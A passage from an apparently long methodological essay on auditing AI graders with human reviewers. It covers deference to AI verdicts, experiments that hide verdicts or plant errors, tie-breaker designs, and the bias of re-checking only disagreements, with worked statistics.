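
Repeating the process would eventually remove most of the errors, but slowly if they are hard to spot. Suppose an auditor working blind catches 30% of a subtle type of error. If she defers half the time, she catches 15%, and 72% of these errors remain after two rounds of correction and retraining, compared with 49% if she never defers. This calculation assumes that each new grader reproduces its training labels exactly.

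Dietz and colleagues warn of a similar danger when models train repeatedly on other models' output. They recommend testing each new version on the same set of human labels to reveal any decline. The people who write those labels need to work without seeing the model's verdict, or the labels may contain the errors the test should detect.

They also used the TREC data to show how a shared grader can distort an evaluation. They reordered the results of 60 search systems by UMBRELA's grades, as a developer might to improve a system. Twelve of the systems then scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the manual labels. The reordering did improve the results, but UMBRELA's grades greatly overstated their quality. If the human assessors had copied those grades, much of this gap would have remained hidden.

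### Keeping the AI's result on file

Changes to the display may reduce deference without hiding the verdict. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested two such changes in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists also received a "normal" or "abnormal" result from a supposed AI, which was wrong for 12 patients.

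In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the final session, they again believed it would stay, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "abnormal". The analysis excludes one of the six radiologists, who doubted the cover story. The deference rates in the table compare how often the radiologists disagreed with the AI's wrong results in each session to how often they would have disagreed based on their first, unaided reading.

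| | No AI | Kept on file | Deleted | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers when the AI's result was wrongly "normal" (4 patients) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Implied deference rate | | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| Unneeded follow-ups when the AI's result was wrongly "abnormal" (8 patients) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Implied deference rate | | 71% | 60% | 60% |

Both changes seem to have helped a little. When the radiologists thought the result would be deleted, they recommended significantly fewer unneeded follow-ups, but the reduction in missed cancers was not significant. When they saw boxes, they missed significantly fewer cancers, but the reduction in unneeded follow-ups was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more reluctant to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement.

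The evidence that the boxes helped is weaker than the percentages make it look. The AI labeled the four cancers it missed "normal", so those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images left readers with more attention to spare. But practice may explain some of the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times.

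The radiologists deferred more often to a wrong "abnormal" than to a wrong "normal", unlike the readers in the eye-tracking experiment with mammograms. Working alone, the radiologists had already recommended a follow-up for about half of those healthy patients, so they may have held their opinions weakly. An organisation should therefore measure deference to passes and fails separately.

The organiser of an audit cannot delete the grader's verdict, because the analyst needs it for comparison. The organiser could instead remove auditors' names before the comparison, or promise that no one will question individual overrides. Bernstein and colleagues' result makes it plausible that either step would reduce deference, but they did not test them.

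### Advice only when it is likely to help

Another option is to show the verdict only when it should improve the auditor's judgment. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 crowdworkers. For each of 50 criminal defendants, participants estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. After each estimate, a program decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate, and the participant could then revise their own.

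Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 earlier human predictions to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. They scored each final estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect estimate scored 1.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
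| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

The researchers could run the last condition only because they knew the outcomes. The program's advantage over constant advice was small but statistically significant. The program also changed the kind of mistakes people made. With a fixed cut-off for high risk, participants wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, down from 38% with constant advice. However, they wrongly classed 51% of those who broke their terms as low-risk, up from 42%.

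People followed advice more readily when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. When participants disagreed with the algorithm, they adopted its exact estimate 31% of the time if they always saw it and 74% of the time if the program chose when to show it. Better timing can't explain the whole increase, because participants who saw the estimate at random adopted it 68% of the time. An auditor who rarely sees a verdict may therefore give it too much weight.

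Showing people advice on every case also changed the estimates they made before seeing it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates learned to almost never predict zero themselves. Participants who never saw its estimates predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than average. This supports the earlier concern that repeatedly showing auditors the grader's verdicts makes their first labels more like the grader's.

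The method is hard to transfer to a grader audit. The auditor must judge first, so it is a form of sequential review. The program must also predict when the grader is right, which is much of what the audit is meant to measure. And with pass-or-fail verdicts, showing the verdict only when the auditor is probably wrong would amount to telling her to change her label.

### Evidence and reasons

Showing the grader's evidence without its verdict may keep some of the benefit. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the people.

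Using the human answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then tested ten kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's label, explanation and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

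As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pointed more strongly to an answer became harmful. An organisation that finds a form of help useful in a pilot should therefore test it again once its auditors have more experience. Also, no person in the study checked the other 1,638 sentences, so any confident mistakes the AI made there remained.

A form can also require the auditor to give a reason for accepting a verdict. This would avoid the bias that Beck and colleagues found when only rejections took extra work. For the equation problem, the form could ask for the value of each side at x = 1, which the auditor can't copy from a comment that the algebra is correct.

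None of these experiments tested requiring people to write a reason. The students in the parser experiment faced a weaker requirement, deleting a mark before approving each word's analysis, and they still deferred. Writing a real reason takes more thought than deleting a mark, but it also takes longer, and six extra seconds per item would cancel all the time saved in the translation study.

### Hiding the verdict at random

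An organisation that shows verdicts can measure deference during its ordinary work. For each item, the software randomly decides whether to display the verdict. The analyst then compares how often auditors disagree with the grader in the two groups:

d = 1 − (disagreement rate when shown / disagreement rate when hidden)

In the worked example, the rates are 10.2% and 20.4%, so d = 1 − 10.2/20.4 = 50%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because random assignment makes the two groups of items alike on average.

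Published figures give a rough range for the deference rate, d. The agreement rates in the TREC support study imply that d was about 36%, if the topics were comparable. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, the majority vote of crowdworkers left out 60% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked unaided, but only 13% to 19% when they saw its suggestions. That implies a deference rate of 68% to 78%, though majority voting may make the effect look larger than it was for individual workers.

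The number of items needed depends on how much deference the organisation wants to detect. Let p₁ be the disagreement rate with the verdict hidden and p₂ the rate with it shown. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size), the number of items in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

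If d is 50%, p₁ is 0.204 and p₂ is 0.102:

n = 7.84 × (0.162 + 0.092) / 0.102² ≈ 190

If d is only 20%, p₂ is 0.163 and the difference between the rates shrinks to 0.041:

n = 7.84 × (0.162 + 0.137) / 0.041² ≈ 1,400

Measuring deference to passes and fails separately takes more items. The analyst would need about 240 passes and 130 fails per group to detect a deference rate of 50% for each verdict. Only 31% of verdicts in the example are fails, so getting enough of them means drawing about 415 items per group.

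These figures hold only if the judgments are independent, but labels from the same auditor tend to be similar because some auditors are stricter than others. If each auditor works in only one group, the analyst multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per auditor and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same auditor. With 50 items per auditor and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and the requirements rise to about 660 and 4,900 items per group.

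Giving every auditor some items with the verdict shown and some with it hidden cancels out differences in strictness between auditors, so the study needs fewer items. It still needs more items if some auditors defer much more than others. Auditors may also learn the grader's habits from the verdicts they see and apply them to items with hidden verdicts, which would make the measured d too small. A few auditors who never see verdicts would provide a check on this.

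Detecting deference is easier than measuring it precisely. With 190 items per group and a measured d of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 70%. Even with 1,400 items per group, it runs from about 40% to 59%, which is too wide to correct the labels on items with visible verdicts. The analyst should therefore estimate the grader's error rate from the hidden group alone. In the example, 1,400 blind labels would give an estimate of 13%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points.

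The result is also a net figure, so if some auditors follow the grader while others override correct verdicts out of distrust, the two effects partly cancel. The analyst needs some items with settled answers to tell whether auditors were right to follow the grader, because disagreement falls either way.

### Planted wrong verdicts

Dietz and colleagues propose showing auditors some wrong labels and rewarding those who catch them. The organiser reverses the correct verdict on items with settled answers, so an auditor who confirms a reversed verdict has missed a known error.

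Planting errors directly measures how many the auditor misses. In the worked example, she would notice 90% of the planted errors with the verdict hidden, but she defers on half of those when she sees it, so she would catch 45%. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The 45% alone doesn't show whether she defers or finds the items difficult. To find out, the organiser can give the same items to other auditors with the verdict hidden. If they catch 90%, deference accounts for the difference.

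Planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones, because a verdict reversed at random often falls on an easy item, where it is obviously wrong. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, invented wrong labels swayed GPT-4.1 much less than an older classifier's real mistakes did. People may respond similarly, so copies of the grader's past errors make better test items.

Planting errors also changes how often auditors expect them. Adding 100 wrong verdicts to the 1,000 items in the example raises the share of wrong verdicts from 13% to 21%. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the translators accepted 84% of the tool's marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it. Hiding verdicts at random avoids this because it adds no errors.

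Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a larger shift when half of the mammograms showed cancer. Without AI, their readers caught 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had caught 61% and cleared 98% on the same mammograms. The researchers think their readers gradually realised that cancer was common and began to flag more cases. The higher cancer rate may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of readings came from different radiologists and a false alarm in a study harms no patient.

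Planting fewer errors would change auditors' expectations less but measure the catch rate less precisely. Adding only 20 would raise the share of wrong verdicts to about 15%, but the margin of error on the catch rate would grow to about 22 percentage points. An organisation that plants errors permanently may welcome the extra vigilance, but one that plants them only during a short test will probably overestimate how careful its auditors are the rest of the time.

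The organiser should also count how often auditors override correct verdicts, because an auditor who rejects every verdict would catch all the planted wrong ones. The software must record the planted verdicts and remove them before anyone calculates an error rate or trains a new grader on the labels.

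## Settling disagreements between auditor and grader

In the worked example, the blind auditor disagrees with the grader on 204 of the 1,000 items. If the organisation needs a final label for each item, someone has to decide which of the two was right.

The simplest rule is to keep the auditor's label. This takes no extra work, but it also keeps the 87 mistakes she made on items the grader got right. The organisation can instead show her the grader's verdict and let her reconsider, as in sequential review, or send the item to a tie-breaker, a second person who judges it without seeing either label.

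In the equation problem, suppose the auditor failed the solution because of x = 1, and the grader passed it. A tie-breaker starts again from the problem and the solution. She fails the solution too if she tests x = 1, but if she only follows the algebra, she unknowingly sides with the grader, and the grader's mistaken pass stands.

The tie-breaker needs the same blinding as the first auditor. If she knows only that an item is in dispute, she can't tell who passed it and who failed it. But if the audit covers only items that the grader passed, the auditor must have failed every disputed item, so the tie-breaker knows both labels.

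### Tie-breakers compared with AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The participants had diagnosed skin lesions and colon growths, judged whether reviews were positive or negative, looked for fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

The original experiments had no tie-breakers, so Berger and colleagues simulated them by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI. If the first person agreed with the AI, that answer stood; otherwise, the second person's answer decided. The researchers compared the results with the final answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

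The tie-break rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from 20%, for experts diagnosing growths in the colon, to 49%, for fake hotel reviews.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer. The tie-break rule was more accurate than these groups in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so having them break ties was little better than chance.

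The two methods differed most in how people settled disagreements with the AI:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who were given the AI's advice usually kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right, much like the veterinary radiologists who rarely revised a diagnosis. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend. However, when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers made the same mistake more than half the time even though they had never seen its answer, presumably because people found those cases hard too.

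The rule still did better because the AI was right 77% of the time. Disagreements in which it was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. At the rates in the table, tie-breakers would settle about 21 disputes correctly in every 100 cases, while advised people would settle about 17.5 correctly. That difference accounts for most of the pooled gain.

The advice data come from studies that presented cases and advice in different orders. In three datasets, people gave their own answer and then revised it. The colon specialists judged videos without advice, then judged the same videos with advice at least two weeks later. In other experiments, people saw the advice together with the case. Where different people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people adopted it by comparing the groups. The 34% and 80% rates therefore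 describe AI advice in general, and might differ in a purely sequential review.

### Final accuracy in the worked example

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of each method. Let a be the accuracy of each person working blind and g the accuracy of the grader, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The accuracy of the tie-break rule is then:

a·g + a(1 − g)·a + (1 − a)g·a

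The first term covers items that both the auditor and the grader get right, the second covers those only the auditor gets right, and the third covers those only the grader gets right. A disagreement is settled correctly only if the tie-breaker is also right, so the second and third terms each have an extra factor of a.

For a person who receives advice, let h be the share of correct opposing verdicts she adopts, and w the share of wrong ones. Her final accuracy is:

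a·g + a(1 − g)(1 − w) + (1 − a)g·h

In the worked example, a is 0.90 and g is 0.87. The tie-break rule gives 0.783 + 0.105 + 0.078, or about 96.7%. For sequential review, h is 0.34 and w is 0.20, based on the rates from the reanalysis. The formula then gives 0.783 + 0.094 + 0.030, or about 90.6%.

The second formula also covers the other designs. If h and w are both 0, the auditor never changes her verdict and her accuracy stays at 90%. If both are 0.5, she defers half the time, as in the verdict-first example, and her accuracy is 88.5%. If both are 1, she always adopts the grader's verdict, so her accuracy is the same as the grader's, 87%.

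| How the final label is chosen | Correct labels | Wrong accepts stopped (of 60) | Correct verdicts overturned (of 870) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| Blind auditor's word stands | 90% | 54 | 87 |
| Verdict-first review | 88.5% | 27 | 44 |
| Auditor reconsiders (sequential) | 90.6% | 43 | 57 |
| Tie-breaker decides | 96.7% | 49 | 9 |

The earlier example of sequential review reached 94.8% because the auditor was more selective. When the grader disagreed with her, she adopted 69% of its correct verdicts and only 10% of its wrong ones.

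The tie-breaker produces the most accurate labels here, mainly by keeping correct verdicts that the auditor would have overturned. But she also lets through about five wrong accepts that the auditor had caught. The tie-break rule stops a wrong accept only if two people notice the error, whereas one is enough when the auditor's decision is final.

The reanalysis shows the same weakness on a larger scale. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break rule's accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than that of people who had the AI's advice, and 17 points lower than that of people working without AI. An audit is meant to find these cases, so the organiser should keep the full list of the auditor's disagreements, even if the tie-breaker's decisions go into the answer key.

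An organisation that particularly wants to avoid wrong accepts could fail every item that the auditor fails, even if the grader passed it, and use the tie-breaker only when the auditor passes an item that the grader failed. In the example, this stops all 54 wrong accepts that the auditor catches and needs only 87 tie-breaks. But it fails 63 correct solutions that the grader had passed, instead of about six, and overall accuracy drops to 91.5%.

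### The cost and choice of a tie-breaker

The full tie-break rule requires 1,204 human judgments for 1,000 items. Without the model grader, two people could judge every item and a third could decide when they differ. If each person is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, this method is 97.2% accurate but takes about 2,180 judgments.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tie-break rule with the three-person vote in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, using six datasets of medical images, deepfakes, forecasts and rearrests. The tie-break rule was more accurate on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tie-break rule on all six. This can happen even when errors are independent. If a grader is right on 95% of items and each person is right on 80%, the tie-break rule is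 right on 94.4%, so its labels would be slightly less accurate than the grader's.

If one auditor is much better than the other, the better one should usually go second. Suppose a trainee is right on 80% of items and an expert on 95%. If errors are independent, the rule is 96% accurate in either order, because it amounts to a majority vote among the trainee, the expert and the grader. But if the trainee goes first, the expert judges only 278 of the 1,000 items.

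The tie-breaker's performance level made a large difference in the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without advice. With a high performer as tie-breaker, the rule beat AI advice by 17 percentage points when the first person was a low performer, and by 5.6 points when the first person was also a high performer. With a low performer as tie-breaker, the rule did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice.

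### When people make the same mistakes

The 96.7% figure is based on the assumption that the tie-breaker is as accurate on disputed items as on others. Disputed items are probably harder. In the ten datasets, people working alone were right on roughly 69% of all cases, but tie-breakers settled only about 62% of disputes correctly.

This makes the comparison in the worked example somewhat unfair to sequential review, because the reconsidering auditor's rates come from real people while the tie-breaker's rate is ideal. If the tie-breaker also had the observed rates (71% when the grader is right and 47% when it is wrong), final accuracy would be 90.0%, slightly below the 90.6% for sequential review, and she would stop only about 25 wrong accepts.

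The order reverses because the grader is right in only 87 of the 204 disputes, whereas the AI was right in most of the disputes Berger and colleagues studied. People who are right on 90% of items would probably break ties better than the participants in that study did. Still, an organisation shouldn't expect a six-point gain without testing its own tie-breakers on disputed items.

Part of the problem is that people tend to make the same mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models this with a second person who repeats the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise judges independently. If the two are equally accurate, that probability equals kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. The repetition is a statistical pattern, so the second person need not have seen the first one's answer.

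If kappa is 0.5, the tie-breaker is right on 95% of the 117 disputes where the auditor was right, but on only 45% of the 87 where the auditor was wrong. Final accuracy falls to 93.3%. More generally, the tie-breaker's gain over the auditor alone is 6.7 percentage points multiplied by 1 minus kappa:

| Kappa between the two people | Final accuracy | Gain over the auditor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 6.7 points |
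| 0.3 | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.8 | 91.3% | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, after allowing for chance. Someone with different training may therefore be a better tie-breaker than an equally accurate colleague trained on the same instructions.

This model leaves out another pattern, in which hard items mislead the grader and both people. In the earlier variation on the worked example, the auditor is right on 70% of the items the grader got wrong and 93% of the rest. If the tie-breaker is equally accurate on each group, final accuracy is 92.9%. The auditor alone would stop 42 of the 60 wrong accepts, but the tie-break rule would stop only 29, because both people have to notice the error and each has a 70% chance of doing so.

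### Why re-checking only disagreements flatters the grader

Tie-breakers see only disputed items, as did the judge who re-assessed 537 disagreements in the TREC support study, so they never find mistakes that the auditor and the grader share. This matters little if the organisation just wants better labels at a reasonable cost, but much more if someone uses the settled labels to calculate how often the grader is wrong.

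Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, use a third test to re-check only the specimens on which the two disagree, and correct the older test's results accordingly. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, says the method is widely used to evaluate DNA-based tests for infectious diseases and calls it biased and unscientific.

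FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem with an invented example of 220 patients. The new test and the older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. Researchers then check only the other nine against a reference standard, which shows that the new test was right about eight. If they replace the older test's results for those nine with the reference results, the new test appears correct for 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test made eight errors, and discrepant analysis shows only one of them.

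Re-checking only the disagreements can turn some of them into agreements but not the reverse, so the new test's apparent performance can only stay the same or improve. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would improve it too.

In a grader audit, suppose a third person who is always right re-checks every disagreement, and the organiser counts the grader errors she confirms. The grader's true error rate in the worked example is 13%, but this method gives a lower figure in each of three situations:

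| How the auditor worked | Disagreements re-checked | Grader errors found | Shared errors missed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, independent errors | 204 | 117 | 13 | 11.7% |
| Blind, more errors on items the grader got wrong | 152 | 91 | 39 | 9.1% |
| Verdict-first, deferring half the time | 102 | 58.5 | 71.5 | 5.9% |

Re-checking only the disagreements underestimates the grader's error rate, and does so most when auditors see the verdict before judging. If an auditor defers to a wrong verdict, the case counts as an agreement and nobody examines it again, so even a perfect re-check of the disagreements misses the error.

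Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that after discrepant analysis, either the original figure or the "resolved" one may be closer to the truth. In the first row of the table, the resolved figure of 11.7% is much closer to the true 13% than the raw disagreement rate of 20.4%. But an organiser who doesn't know how many errors the auditor and the grader share can't tell which figure to trust.

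A related problem is that scoring the grader against the tie-breaker's final labels undercounts its errors, because its own verdicts helped to produce those labels. In the worked example, the grader is wrong on 130 items but differs from the final labels on only 114. If the grader, auditor and tie-breaker are all misled by the same hard items, the grader is still wrong on 130 but differs on only 68. The FDA advises against comparing a new test with any procedure that uses the new test's own result.

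A similar procedure appears in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, which compares two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, the researchers retested only the specimens on which the two tests disagreed, and scored each test against the majority of the three results. They also reported the agreement between the two tests, without claiming that either was correct. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the researchers used further tests to investigate disagreements but did not recalculate performance from the findings. An audit report can do the same by giving the original comparison first and the tie-breaker's findings separately.

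### Re-checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to re-check some of the agreements as well. The FDA describes a design that applies the reference standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements. The analyst then scales up the errors found in the sample to estimate the number among all the agreements.

Take the second row of the table, where the auditor and the grader disagree on 152 items and agree on 848. The third person re-checks all 152 and finds 91 grader errors. She also re-checks 200 agreements chosen at random and finds, say, nine more errors. The estimated total is:

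91 + 848 × (9 / 200) ≈ 129

This gives an estimated grader error rate of 12.9%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points for these 1,000 items. Re-checking only the disagreements would have given 9.1%, and the simple formula for blind labels would have given 6.5%. That formula assumes independent errors, but the new estimate doesn't. The new estimate also takes 352 re-checks instead of 1,000.

Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that the rest are correct. If the third person re-checked 50 of the 848 agreements and found no errors, there could still be as many as about 50 errors among the 848, at the 95% confidence level. If she re-checked 200 and found none, there could still be as many as about 13.

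Hawkins and colleagues work out a more general version, in which the analyst samples separately from each combination of results. In a grader audit, the four groups would be items that the auditor and grader both passed, items that both failed, and the two kinds of disagreement. The analyst multiplies the share of errors found in each sample by that group's share of all items, then adds up the results. An organisation worried about items being wrongly accepted can then take a larger sample of those that both passed.

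In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues re-check 200 from each of the four groups. Judged against the imperfect older test, the new test seems to detect 90% of diseased specimens, but the re-checks raise the estimate to 95.6%. If they had not used the older test's results to group the specimens, they would have needed about 1,450 checks instead of 800 for the same precision.

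Mixing agreements and disagreements in one shuffled queue also keeps the person who re-checks them from knowing which items are disputed. If she received only disputed items, she would know that someone had found fault with the output or the grader's verdict, and might look for a problem until she found one. In the example, 152 of the 352 items would be disputed.

She must be much more reliable than the first auditor. If she were also right on only 90% of items, with errors independent of the grader's, she would wrongly reject a tenth of the grader's correct verdicts. The estimated error rate would then be about 20.4%, no better than the blind auditor's raw disagreement rate. For the equation problem, she could get a dependable answer by substituting both values of x into the original equation. For essays or open-ended research tasks, the organisation might need a panel of experts who agree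 on the criteria before they see any of the grader's results.
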